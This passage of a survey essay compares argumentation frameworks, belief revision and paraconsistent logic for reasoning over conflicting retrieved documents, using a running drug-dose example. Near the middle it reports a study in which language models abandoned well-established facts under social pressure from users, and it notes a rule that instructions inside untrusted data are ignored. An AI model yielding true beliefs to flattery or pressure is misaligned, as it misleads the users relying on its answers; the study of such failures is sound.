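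The repair has two parts. The first is to add the transposition of every strict rule, which swaps the rule's conclusion with one of its conditions and negates both. For example, "married → has a wife" also gives "no wife → not married". The bachelor argument can then conclude "not married", which attacks the claim that John is married, and the marriage argument can conclude "not a bachelor". Grounded semantics then accepts only the claims about the ring and the late nights.

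Preferred semantics still fails at this point if arguments may rebut strict conclusions. "Married" can attack "not married", and "bachelor" can attack "not a bachelor", so the pair defends itself. The second part of the repair therefore bans attacks on strict conclusions. With both parts in place, the postulates hold under grounded, preferred and complete semantics. Modgil and Prakken extend the guarantee to arguments with preferences, if the axioms are consistent and the preference ordering meets some further conditions. The last-link and weakest-link orderings both meet those conditions.

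A drawback of the ban is that people do seem to argue against strict conclusions directly. Bowers and colleagues cite an empirical study as evidence and use a variant called ASPIC−, which permits such attacks. They evaluate it under grounded semantics, where Caminada and Amgoud found that transposition is enough.

Caminada and Amgoud warn that giving the system every inference that is valid in classical logic would bring back explosion, where anything follows from a contradiction. From "the limit is 40 mg" and "the limit is not 40 mg" the system could build an argument that the drug is unsafe for newborns, and that argument would attack a sound study of newborns. Grounded semantics would then leave the study undecided because of a conflict about adult doses. Dung's theory protects unrelated arguments only if the rules don't create attacks on them, and transposition adds far fewer rules than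 classical logic does.

Systems built on language models can miss conflicts in a similar way. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) have a model label pairs of retrieved items as supporting, contradicting or neither. When two items contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. Suppose one page recommends 20 mg every morning, another recommends a further 20 mg every evening, and a third sets a maximum of 30 mg a day. Any two of these are compatible, so checking pairs finds no attack, and the grounded extension contains all three even though the two doses together exceed the maximum.

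Equal scores cause a simpler failure. In Han and colleagues' system, a tie produces no attack, so if two equally credible government pages give 40 mg and 20 mg, and nothing else attacks them, the system accepts both. This does limited damage in their design because a language model is given all the evidence when it writes the final answer. The damage would be serious in a system that used the grounded extension as its answer.

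### Numbers instead of verdicts

Gradual semantics gives each argument a strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. The usual setting is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before the semantics accounts for the other arguments.

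Let a claim have base score β, attackers with strengths a₁, a₂, … and supporters with strengths s₁, s₂, …. The rule called DF-QuAD first combines each side:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…
S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A side with no arguments counts as 0. The final strength is

β + (1 − β)(S − A) if S ≥ A
β − β(A − S) if A > S

so net support moves the claim part of the way towards 1, and net attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

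Quadratic energy, which Han and colleagues set out in the same notation as DF-QuAD, adds the strengths up instead:

E = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …)
h = E² / (1 + E²)

The final strength is β + (1 − β)h if E is positive or zero, and β − βh if it is negative.

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, S − A = 0.2 and the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Under quadratic energy, E is also 0.2, but squaring shrinks small differences, so h = 0.04 / 1.04 ≈ 0.038 and the claim reaches only about 0.52.

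| Claim with base score 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter 0.8, attacker 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.519 |
| Four supporters at 0.8, attacker 0.6 | 0.699 | 0.936 |
| Supporter 0.9, two attackers at 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.495 |

The second row is relevant to repetition, which made no difference in Dung's theory. Under DF-QuAD, combined support can never exceed 1, so extra supporters can't raise this claim's strength above 0.70, however many there are. Under quadratic energy, enough extra supporters can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. Neither rule distinguishes independent reports from copies.

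Freedman and colleagues label a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5, a threshold they chose without tuning. By that standard, the claim in the third row is true under DF-QuAD but false under quadratic energy, because two middling objections add up to more under quadratic energy. It is hard to see how to decide which rule is right in general.

Reinstatement becomes a matter of degree. An example considering only one chain has the register (assumed base score 0.9) attack the newsletter (0.5), which attacks the notice (0.8). Under DF-QuAD, the newsletter alone would cut the notice's strength to 0.40, but the register reduces the newsletter's strength to 0.05, so the notice recovers to 0.76. The mutual attack between the notice and the leaflet is harder to calculate because each strength depends on the other. Freedman and colleagues avoid such cycles by using only trees. Han and colleagues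 describe a continuous version of quadratic energy for cyclic graphs, in which all strengths start at their base scores and adjust together until they settle.

A final strength of 0.76 does not mean a 76% probability that the limit is 20 mg, because nothing in the formulas ties strengths to how often such claims turn out to be true. The formulas also need base scores, which Freedman and colleagues get by asking a language model. Their method does at least let a user dispute a particular score and see what changes.

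### Does the ranking do all the work?

A sceptic could accept the formalism and still object that the ranking of sources determines the answer. Once a designer has decided that regulators outrank newsletters and new documents outrank old ones, it is unclear what the semantics adds.

Formal argumentation semantics adds very little in some cases. Suppose that every source has its own rank and attacks only run from a higher source to a lower one. A short loop can then compute the grounded extension by going through the sources from the top down and keeping each one unless it is attacked by a source already kept. By the time the loop reaches a source, it has dealt with all possible attackers, so the result matches the labelling procedure exactly. Writing the loop requires no knowledge of Dung's theory. Han and colleagues' credibility scores produce graphs of this kind, apart from ties.

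The loop still differs from the cruder rule of discarding everything a higher-ranked source contradicts, because that rule does not allow reinstatement.

Undercutting attacks are a harder problem for the sceptic, because a lower-ranked document can undercut a higher-ranked one. Suppose the newsletter undercuts the notice, the notice ranks above the leaflet, and the register ranks above the newsletter. The answer is then 20 mg with the register and 40 mg without it. A rule that takes the dose from the highest-ranked document stating one gives 20 mg in both cases, because it ignores that the notice's standing depends on the register.

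In Modgil and Prakken's main example, a preference between two arguments about one claim, t, also settles the status of another claim, r, which appears in neither argument. One argument concludes r, a second uses t to undercut a step in the first, and a third argues against t. Assume that no other attack on the second argument succeeds. Then r is accepted under every standard semantics if the third argument is preferred to the second's subargument for t, and under none if the preference is reversed. With no preference, there are two preferred extensions, and r belongs to one of them.

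The reply to the sceptic is therefore sound but modest. The semantics applies a ranking through chains of attack and defence, which matters most when the ranking has gaps or when sources bear on the question only indirectly. But it applies a bad ranking in the same way, and ASPIC+ does not correct for this because Modgil and Prakken let users choose any preferences.

### Orders of authority among instructions

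AI laboratories have also published rankings for instructions. The best known is in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. For example, a safety boundary overrides a user's request for help with a bomb. A user's request to be roasted generally overrides the default policy against abuse, because that policy has less authority than the user.

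The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, retains a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, Newsroom America, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The February 2025 version also broke ties within a level by favouring explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later ones over earlier ones, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

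Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It names Anthropic, operators who build on the models, and users as the parties Claude serves, and puts Anthropic's specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness. But its heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values are not a preference ordering in the ASPIC+ sense.

OpenAI's levels translate easily into ASPIC+. Each instruction becomes a defeasible rule, and its level becomes its rank. Since instructions are norms, last-link looks like the right way to compare arguments, but it ignores doubt about earlier steps. Suppose a developer tells a medical assistant to give nurses full dosing information, and a lower-ranked default tells it to give only general advice. A user claims to be a nurse. Under last-link, the developer's rule beats the default however doubtful the claim, because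 the step from "claims to be a nurse" to "is a nurse" is not the last one. Under weakest-link, the doubtful step counts, and the default can win. Modgil and Prakken's suggestion to use last-link for norms and weakest-link for facts doesn't settle which to use here, because the argument involves both. A designer would probably want to test the factual claim separately before applying any order of authority.

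An order of authority among instructions also does not rank evidence. In the February 2025 version, untrusted data ranked last, below users and default guidelines, and the model was to ignore any instructions in it by default. The leaflet, the notice, the newsletter and the register would all count as untrusted data, so they would have the same rank.

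## Belief revision and merging: changing beliefs as little as possible

Argumentation semantics considers all four documents in the drug-limit example at once, whereas belief revision starts with a reasoner who must fit one new sentence into existing beliefs. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the theory its standard form, known as AGM after their initials. For example, a model that believes Argentina is the world champion and then reads that Spain has won should change its belief about the champion and keep its other beliefs.

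### The postulates

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything following from them. Nobody actually believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read K as what a person is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. Let K * p be the set of beliefs after the reasoner takes in p. A rational revision meets eight postulates:

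- Closure: K * p contains all its own logical consequences.
- Success: K * p contains p.
- Inclusion: K * p contains nothing beyond what follows from K and p together.
- Vacuity: if K doesn't contradict p, K * p contains everything that follows from K and p together.
- Consistency: K * p is consistent unless p contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: two logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, however they are worded.
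- Superexpansion: revising by "p and q" yields nothing beyond what follows from K * p and q together.
- Subexpansion: if K * p doesn't contradict q, revising by "p and q" yields everything that follows from K * p and q together.

Inclusion and vacuity together mean that a reasoner adds new information to its existing beliefs if it doesn't contradict them. Superexpansion and subexpansion extend this to information in two parts. Learning both parts at once should have the same effect as revising by one and then adding the other, provided the second part is compatible with the revised beliefs.

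When p contradicts K, the reasoner first gives up enough to stop believing "not p" and then adds p. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson find the largest parts of K that don't imply "not p", select the best of them, and keep what the selected parts have in common. Gärdenfors later ranked beliefs by their value in inquiry, so that the reasoner gives up a single observation before a law of nature. Adam Grove pictured spheres of possible worlds around the current beliefs and revised those beliefs by moving to the nearest worlds in which p holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these three methods produce the same revisions as long as the choice of "best" parts follows a transitive ranking.

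The strongest argument for AGM is that people with quite different pictures of minimal change arrived at the same eight rules. A method that breaks any of these rules cannot be based on a coherent ranking. AGM also requires the whole belief set to be consistent, so no AGM reasoner could believe all three of the dosing pages that passed the pairwise check.

Despite the aim of minimal change, the AGM postulates allow a reasoner to discard every old belief whenever one of them conflicts with the input, a policy that Hans Rott called "amnesic". An assistant that followed it would lose everything it knew about newborns when it read a new adult dose that contradicted the old one. Most of Dung's semantics protect unrelated arguments automatically, but AGM needs an additional postulate to protect unrelated beliefs. Rohit Parikh proposed one that divides beliefs into parts that share no vocabulary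 and allows changes only to the parts that the input concerns.

### Distance between possible worlds

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated AGM in terms of possible worlds, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. A reasoner ranks the worlds by plausibility, with those that fit the current beliefs at the top. Revising by p selects the most plausible worlds in which p holds:

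[K * p] = min([p], ≤)

Here [p] is the set of worlds in which p is true, and ≤ is the ranking that goes with K. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a method satisfies the eight postulates exactly when it follows this rule for some such ranking.

Mukesh Dalal proposed basing the ranking on each world's distance from K. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) defines this distance as the number of basic facts on which the world differs from the nearest world that K allows.

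Two facts matter in the drug-limit example: whether the limit is 20 mg or 40 mg, and whether the notice is in force or withdrawn. The connecting rule excludes a limit of 20 mg with a withdrawn notice, which leaves three worlds:

- W1: 20 mg, in force
- W2: 40 mg, withdrawn
- W3: 40 mg, in force

W1 and W2 differ on both facts, and W3 differs from each of them on one. Suppose the assistant starts with no opinion, reads the documents in order, and revises its beliefs using Dalal's operator.

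1. The leaflet (a) gives 40 mg, so the assistant keeps W2 and W3.
2. The notice (b) gives 20 mg. Only W1 has that limit, so the assistant moves to W1.
3. The newsletter (c) reports the withdrawal. Only W2 has a withdrawn notice, so the assistant moves to W2.
4. The register (d) lists the notice as in force, which is true in W1 and W3. W1 differs from W2 on two facts and W3 on only one, so the assistant moves to W3.

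The assistant now believes that the notice is in force and that the limit is 40 mg. This is strange, because the withdrawal was its only reason for giving up 20 mg. But after step 3 its beliefs consist only of W2, as they would if it had never read the notice, so returning to 20 mg counts as an extra change.

### Remembering the ranking

Lexicographic revision avoids this by carrying the whole ranking forward. Each input moves every world in which it is true ahead of every world in which it is false, and preserves the old order within both groups. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) writes this as an operation on classes of equally plausible worlds, C(0), C(1) and so on, with the most plausible first. Revising by a set of worlds A gives

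[C(0) ∩ A, C(1) ∩ A, …, C(0) \ A, C(1) \ A, …]

where C(0) ∩ A is the part of C(0) inside A and C(0) \ A is the part outside it. All three worlds start level.

1. After a: W2 and W3 level, then W1.
2. After b: W1, then W2 and W3 level.
3. After c: W2, then W1, then W3.
4. After d: W1, then W3, then W2.

The assistant ends with W1, so the limit is 20 mg. In step 3 the newsletter moved W2 to the top, but W1 stayed ahead of W3 because of the notice. When the register moved W2 to the bottom, that earlier preference for W1 over W3 left W1 on top.

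Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision. One of them requires that when an input contradicts the one just before it, the reasoner ends up with the beliefs it would have had without the earlier input. The register contradicts the newsletter, so the assistant should settle on 20 mg, as if it had never read the newsletter. Dalal's operator violates this postulate in this example, but lexicographic revision satisfies all four.

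Lexicographic revision gets the dose right partly by luck. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023) states the method's principle as "the last-coming formula makes the bulk of the ordering". The method follows the register because the register comes last, and would follow the newsletter if the order were reversed.

The assistant can instead store only the sentences it has accepted directly, which logicians call a belief base, and treat everything else as derived. Then 20 mg displaces 40 mg, the withdrawal displaces 20 mg, and the register displaces the withdrawal. The assistant believed in 40 mg after step 3 only because the withdrawal implied it, so that belief disappears too. It is left believing that the notice is in force, with no belief about the dose, which matches the grounded extension {d}. Three reasonable ways of changing beliefs minimally therefore give three different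 results, 40 mg, 20 mg and no dose.

The ranking in lexicographic revision still doesn't record where a belief came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why that matters with an example. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Under AGM's standard account of giving up beliefs, the reader then goes back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

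Minimal change is also an unreliable way to reach the truth. Aravanis summarises work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, who treated revision methods as ways of learning from a stream of observations. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can learn whatever any method can learn, but a method that changes the ranking as little as possible can't always do so.

Revision also assumes that the world has stayed the same while the reasoner learned more about it. When the world itself has changed, logicians call the process updating. Suppose someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If they hear that it holds a book, they can conclude that there is no magazine, but they can't conclude this if they hear that somebody has since put a book there. The leaflet and the notice may likewise both have been right when they appeared. Once the claims are dated,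 the remaining question is whether the 2024 limit still applies, and the newsletter and the register disagree about that.

### Believing whatever arrives

In all these calculations the assistant believed each document as soon as it read it, because the success postulate requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates, since a reasoner may find some claims too implausible to believe on any evidence. Success seems especially ill-suited to retrieved text, because a retriever selects pages for their relevance to the question, and a false page can be as relevant as a true one. It would also require a model to believe that the capital of Poland is London if a prompt said so.

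One way to keep the success postulate is to give the assistant reports of claims instead of the claims themselves. The assistant can safely accept "The newsletter reports a withdrawal" because it is true. But AGM was not designed to reason about such reports. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that a revised belief set contains p but not the fact that somebody told the reasoner p. The assistant also needs a rule that what a newsletter reports is presumably true before it can conclude anything about the dose from the report. That is a defeasible rule of the kind ASPIC+ uses, so weighing the sources again requires argumentation.

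Theorists of non-prioritised revision drop success instead. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. A model with the capital of Poland in its core would ignore the prompt about London. In semi-revision, the reasoner accepts a conflicting input only if the input is worth more than the beliefs it would displace. In selective revision, the reasoner can accept part of an input, such as a newsletter's report of a new dose without its explanation for the change.

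Credibility-limited revision uses a fixed set of credible sentences. The reasoner revises normally by anything in the set and ignores everything else. If the reported withdrawal is not in the set, document c has no effect, document d agrees with what the assistant already believes, and the assistant ends at 20 mg even with Dalal's operator. But because the set contains sentences rather than sources, the assistant would also ignore a withdrawal announced on the regulator's own website. To prevent that, a designer would have to make credibility depend on the source, which would again require a ranking of sources. AGM provides little help in building that ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory requires preferences but gives limited guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is intractable in the worst case,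 so a large system would have to approximate it.

### Merging the sources instead

Belief merging may suit retrieved documents better than revision because it treats all sources alike, and the order of retrieved documents usually carries no information. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed a general theory of merging in which fixed constraints limit the possible outcomes. One of their rules measures how far each world allowed by the constraints is from satisfying each source, adds up the distances, and keeps the worlds with the smallest total.

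| World | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: 20 mg, in force | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| W2: 40 mg, withdrawn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| W3: 40 mg, in force | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three worlds tie at 2, so the assistant learns nothing from the documents, not even whether the notice is in force. This looks worse than the grounded extension {d}, which depended on the register's attack being one-way. If the newsletter attacks back, the grounded extension is empty too.

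Merging can express the same preferences through weights. If the register counts double, W1 and W3 tie at 2 and W2 scores 3, so the notice is in force but the dose is undecided. If the notice also counts double, W1 has the lowest score at 2, with W3 at 3 and W2 at 4, so the limit is 20 mg. However, doubling a document's weight has the same effect as retrieving a second copy of it.

The tie also depends on how the connecting rule is applied. The table applies it only to the outcome, so the notice contributes only a limit of 20 mg. A designer could instead read each document together with the rule. The notice would then be true only in W1 and the newsletter only in W2, and these worlds are a distance of 2 apart. W3 lies halfway between them and wins with a total distance of 2, against 3 for each of the others. The patient would get 40 mg because W3 is a good compromise between the documents,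 which is a poor basis for choosing a dose.

Revision can also work on an attack graph. Mailly (2016), in *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision*, starts from the fact that people leave premises unstated, so someone reconstructing their arguments may include attacks that don't belong in the graph. If a trusted source then says that a certain argument should be accepted, the system changes as few attacks as possible to accept it. In the drug-limit graph, if a pharmacist vouches for the notice, the system could accept it by removing only the attack from the leaflet.

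### Applying revision to language models

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that correcting a model by adjusting its weights until it gives a new answer to a question is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence, so it is unclear whether a rational model should accept or resist it. An edit can also leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American or both Canadian, and it is hard to say which of these worlds is closer to ours.

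AGM has no degrees of belief, so Hase and colleagues used Bayesian probability as their standard instead. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an invented world where, for example, a person's place of education made some occupations likelier than others. They then edited single facts in the model's weights and compared its answers with those of a statistical program that updated correctly on the same evidence. The model gave the edited fact correctly every time. But when the edit should also have changed a related answer, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. Hase and colleagues allow that a larger model might do better. A model that reads a correction in its prompt, rather than having its weights edited, may also be better at working out the consequences.

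Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, leave the weights alone and revise the model's answers. They wrote 390 case files, such as scheduling problems and access rules, each with a series of related questions. For each question the model says whether the file implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The procedure then has four steps:

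1. The model translates its answer into a logical formula.
2. A solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, checks the formula against the case file and the earlier answers.
3. If they can't all be true, the solver identifies a group of answers that clash.
4. The model sees the clash and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the formula or retract earlier answers. If two attempts fail, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

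Across five models, the share of question series with fully consistent answers rose from 52% to 91%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. The procedure took about one and a half times as long as direct answering. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, consistency rose from 56% to 94%, but its initial consistency is 62% in another comparison in the same paper, so the exact gain is uncertain.

Most of the improvement came from detecting clashes. Checking alone, with "unknown" as the fallback, reached 84%. Repairing only the latest answer reached 89%, so allowing the procedure to retract earlier answers, the step most like belief revision, added only two points. The procedure also reverses AGM's priorities by preferring the repair that retracts the fewest earlier answers, so it tends to keep old commitments over new ones.

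Salla and colleagues also assume that the case file is consistent. If it contained the four drug documents as plain facts, the solver would find a contradiction that no change to the model's answers could remove. The procedure would first need a rule for choosing among the documents.

### Does a model have beliefs to revise?

AGM begins with a belief set, but a language model has only weights. Hase and colleagues point out that a model trained on text by millions of people may be better described as simulating many believers than as being one, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. The model may also be more like a database, whose owners are responsible for keeping it consistent. Nor is it obvious that training a model to predict text would teach it to revise beliefs. But they also note that later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, and that models sometimes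 learn more from reliable sources than from noisy ones.

Levi's reading of K offers another reply. People don't carry a list of their beliefs either, and AGM describes what they are committed to. We can test whether a model's answers before and after new information satisfy the postulates without finding sentences in its weights, and tests such as Belief-R do something similar. Aravanis goes further for simple networks whose inputs and outputs are only 0 or 1. Everything such a network computes can be written as a logical formula, which serves as its belief set, and each training step can be described as a revision followed by a contraction. But this holds for any training step, including one that makes the network worse, so it doesn't show that training is rational revision.

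Treating answers as commitments works only if they are reasonably stable. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, count a model as believing a claim if it endorses the claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They pressed eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to abandon five well-established claims, and in some conversations the models reversed or suspended them. Some models accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. No evidence about Spain had come up, so under AGM there was no reason to change any belief. Some of the newer models held out longer. These conversations show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do.

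The difficulty is smaller for conflicts between documents, where the sentences to revise are in the prompt. For a model's own beliefs, a developer can keep an explicit store outside the weights. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built one that records each claim with its origin and a confidence score. It accepts a user's correction of a stored belief if the confidence is below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supports the correction. This is a form of credibility-limited revision, though Cochinescu cites AGM only as an ancestor. With a model of only half a billion parameters, the store accepted true corrections more often than false ones (44% against 15%), but it still rejected more than half of the true ones.

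## Paraconsistent reasoning: keeping the contradiction and limiting its effects

Belief revision and belief merging both reach consistency by giving up some information. Paraconsistent logicians don't think this is always worthwhile. They keep the contradictory claims and change the rules of inference to limit what follows from them. A logic counts as paraconsistent if it rejects explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every claim, so many different systems qualify. Using one doesn't require believing that some contradictions are true. Graham Priest holds that view, called dialetheism, but a hospital could use a paraconsistent database simply because its records contain mistakes.

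### The case for leaving a conflict alone

Choosing between conflicting claims without good grounds discards information. In the drug-limit example, the assistant that used Dalal's operator ended with a limit of 40 mg because it had kept no record of the notice. If it had stored both figures and marked them as disputed, it could still have recovered the right one.

Inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable. An author who has checked every claim in a long book believes each of them, but also believes that the book contains an error somewhere, since nearly all long books do. These beliefs can't all be true, yet the author has no clear reason to drop any particular claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this "paradox of the preface" as an objection to standard belief revision, which cannot represent the author's beliefs. Similarly, a store of ten thousand retrieved pages probably contains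 an error somewhere, even if there is good reason to believe each page.

Physicists have worked with inconsistent theories too. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, but the model also includes Maxwell's equations, under which such an electron must radiate. Physicists used the model without inferring arbitrary claims about electrons from this contradiction.

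A paraconsistent logic is useful even to designers who want to repair every conflict, because the contradictions they haven't found would otherwise produce nonsense answers. This is not a reason to leave a conflict unresolved for good, and physicists did eventually replace Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom.

### Belnap's four values

In 1977 Nuel Belnap published a paper on how a computer should think. His computer answers questions by deduction from a database, and the people who supply its data sometimes contradict each other or leave things out. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, explain that Belnap's values record what the sources have told the computer, which may differ from what is true:

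- True (T): some source has affirmed the claim and none has denied it.
- False (F): some source has denied it and none has affirmed it.
- Both (B): sources have affirmed it and denied it.
- Neither (N): no source has addressed it.

Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, treats each value as a pair, with support for the claim in first place and support against it in second. T is then (1, 0), F is (0, 1), B is (1, 1) and N is (0, 0). The rules for "not", "and" and "or" are short:

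- "Not X" swaps the two places.
- "X and Y" has support if both parts have it, and has support against it if either part does.
- "X or Y" has support if either part has it, and has support against it only if both parts do.

The full tables follow from these rules.

| X | not X |
|---|---|
| T | F |
| B | B |
| N | N |
| F | T |

| X and Y | Y = T | Y = B | Y = N | Y = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = T | T | B | N | F |
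| X = B | B | B | F | F |
| X = N | N | F | N | F |
| X = F | F | F | F | F |

| X or Y | Y = T | Y = B | Y = N | Y = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = T | T | T | T | T |
| X = B | T | B | T | B |
| X = N | T | T | N | N |
| X = F | T | B | N | F |

The value of "B and N" is false, which looks odd. Nobody has affirmed the N claim, so the conjunction has no support, and somebody has denied the B claim, which counts against it.

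In the drug-limit example, the notice affirms that the limit is 20 mg, and the leaflet denies it if the designer enters "40 mg" as a denial of 20 mg. The newsletter affirms that the regulator withdrew the notice, and the register denies that. The claims about the limit and the withdrawal therefore both have the value B, while "the drug is safe for newborns" has the value N.

A new document can add support for or against a claim, but it can't remove any. A claim can go from N to T and then to B, but never back. Neither the order of the documents nor repeating one therefore affects the final values. But B is permanent, so the 20 mg claim stays at B even if the regulator confirms the notice tomorrow. The values also don't record sources, so one anonymous web page can turn a claim from T to B even when the regulator and fifty pharmacists support it.

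### Where the proof of explosion breaks down

An inference is valid in Belnap's logic if its conclusion has support (T or B) whenever all its premises do. Let L be "the daily limit is 40 mg", with value B, and let Q be "the drug is safe for newborns", with value N. Both L and "not L" have support and Q has none, so Q doesn't follow from them.

The classical proof went from L to "L or Q", then used "not L" to rule out L and concluded Q. The first step still works, since "L or Q" is T when L is B and Q is N. The last step fails because one source may affirm L while another denies it, so "not L" no longer rules L out.

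Logicians call that last step disjunctive syllogism, and losing it rules out some ordinary inferences. Suppose one page states that the drug comes as tablets or syrup, and another that it doesn't come as syrup. Most readers would conclude that it comes as tablets. Belnap's logic doesn't allow this inference even though no page disputes the syrup claim, because a valid inference has to work for every assignment of values, including those where the syrup claim is B. Changing the truth tables wouldn't help, because adding disjunctive syllogism brings explosion back in any logic that allows the step from X to "X or Y" and lets people chain steps together.

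The logic can't apply conditional rules either. With only "not", "and" and "or" available, "if X then Y" has to mean "not X or Y", so applying the rule is another use of disjunctive syllogism. Suppose the assistant has only the notice, the newsletter and the rule that a withdrawn notice means a limit of 40 mg. It can conclude that the limit is 20 mg and that the regulator withdrew the notice, but it can't infer the 40 mg limit from the withdrawal, so the 20 mg figure looks undisputed. Antunes and Rodrigues count the lack of a working conditional as a drawback and turn to a related logic, David Nelson's N4, which adds one and still blocks explosion. With N4 the assistant can apply the rule, and the 20 mg claim correctly comes out as B.

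N4 doesn't restore disjunctive syllogism, but Diderik Batens's adaptive logics do so provisionally. They treat every claim as free of contradiction until the reasoning shows otherwise. The assistant concludes that the drug comes as tablets, then withdraws this conclusion if it finds a contradiction about the syrup. Deriving a contradiction from documents already in the store may take several steps, so the assistant can withdraw a conclusion even when no new document has arrived. Of these systems, adaptive logics are probably the closest to how people reason with unreliable files.

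Designers can also mark selected claims as reliable. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) uses a logic in which this mark restores classical reasoning for the claim, including explosion. If a designer marks the claim about the withdrawal because an official register covers it, but the newsletter's conflicting report is still in the store, every sentence again follows from the contradiction. The mark applies to the claim rather than its source, so the designer has to resolve any conflict over a claim before marking it.

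### Maximal consistent subsets

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to keep classical logic and apply it only to consistent parts of the information. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of premises that becomes inconsistent if any other premise from the information is added. For the four documents, these subsets are {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. The notice and the newsletter can't appear together because of the rule connecting them, which is treated as fixed here. If the reasoner could drop the rule like any other premise, {b, c} would be a fourth subset, in which the regulator has withdrawn the notice and the limit is 20 mg anyway.

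*Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (2018) notes that argumentation systems can reproduce this kind of reasoning. The subsets alone don't determine which conclusions to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the most permissive policy to Rescher and Manor, and *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) compares stricter policies.

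| A claim follows if it follows from… | Result for the four documents |
|---|---|
| at least one maximal consistent subset | 40 mg, 20 mg, withdrawn, in force |
| every maximal consistent subset | no figure for the limit, and nothing on the notice's standing |
| the premises that belong to no conflict | nothing about this drug |

Under the first policy, the assistant can derive 40 mg and 20 mg separately but not "40 mg and 20 mg", since no subset contains both. It still has incompatible answers. The last policy is too cautious to be useful here because every document belongs to at least one of the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}.

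The second policy yields only weaker claims about the limit, not a figure. Every subset puts the limit at 20 mg or 40 mg, so it follows that 60 mg a day is too much and that 20 mg a day is allowed. These are floating conclusions, and Horty's worry about sources that discredit each other applies to them.

The results of all three policies depend on how the designer divides the text into sentences. Suppose the leaflet also advises taking the drug with food, which nobody disputes. If the designer stores the leaflet as one long sentence, {b, d} lacks both the 40 mg and the advice about food, so the advice no longer follows from every subset. It does follow if the designer stores the two claims as separate sentences. Belnap's logic avoids this problem because a source that affirms "X and Y" also affirms X.

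Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch developed a variant that uses the smallest number of consistent groups that together cover all the premises. Here that number is two, and the groups have to be {a, c} and {b, d}. A claim follows if, in every such division, some group implies it. The assistant can then derive "the regulator withdrew the notice and the limit is 40 mg" and also "the notice is in force and the limit is 20 mg", but not the mixed claim that the notice is in force and the limit is 40 mg.

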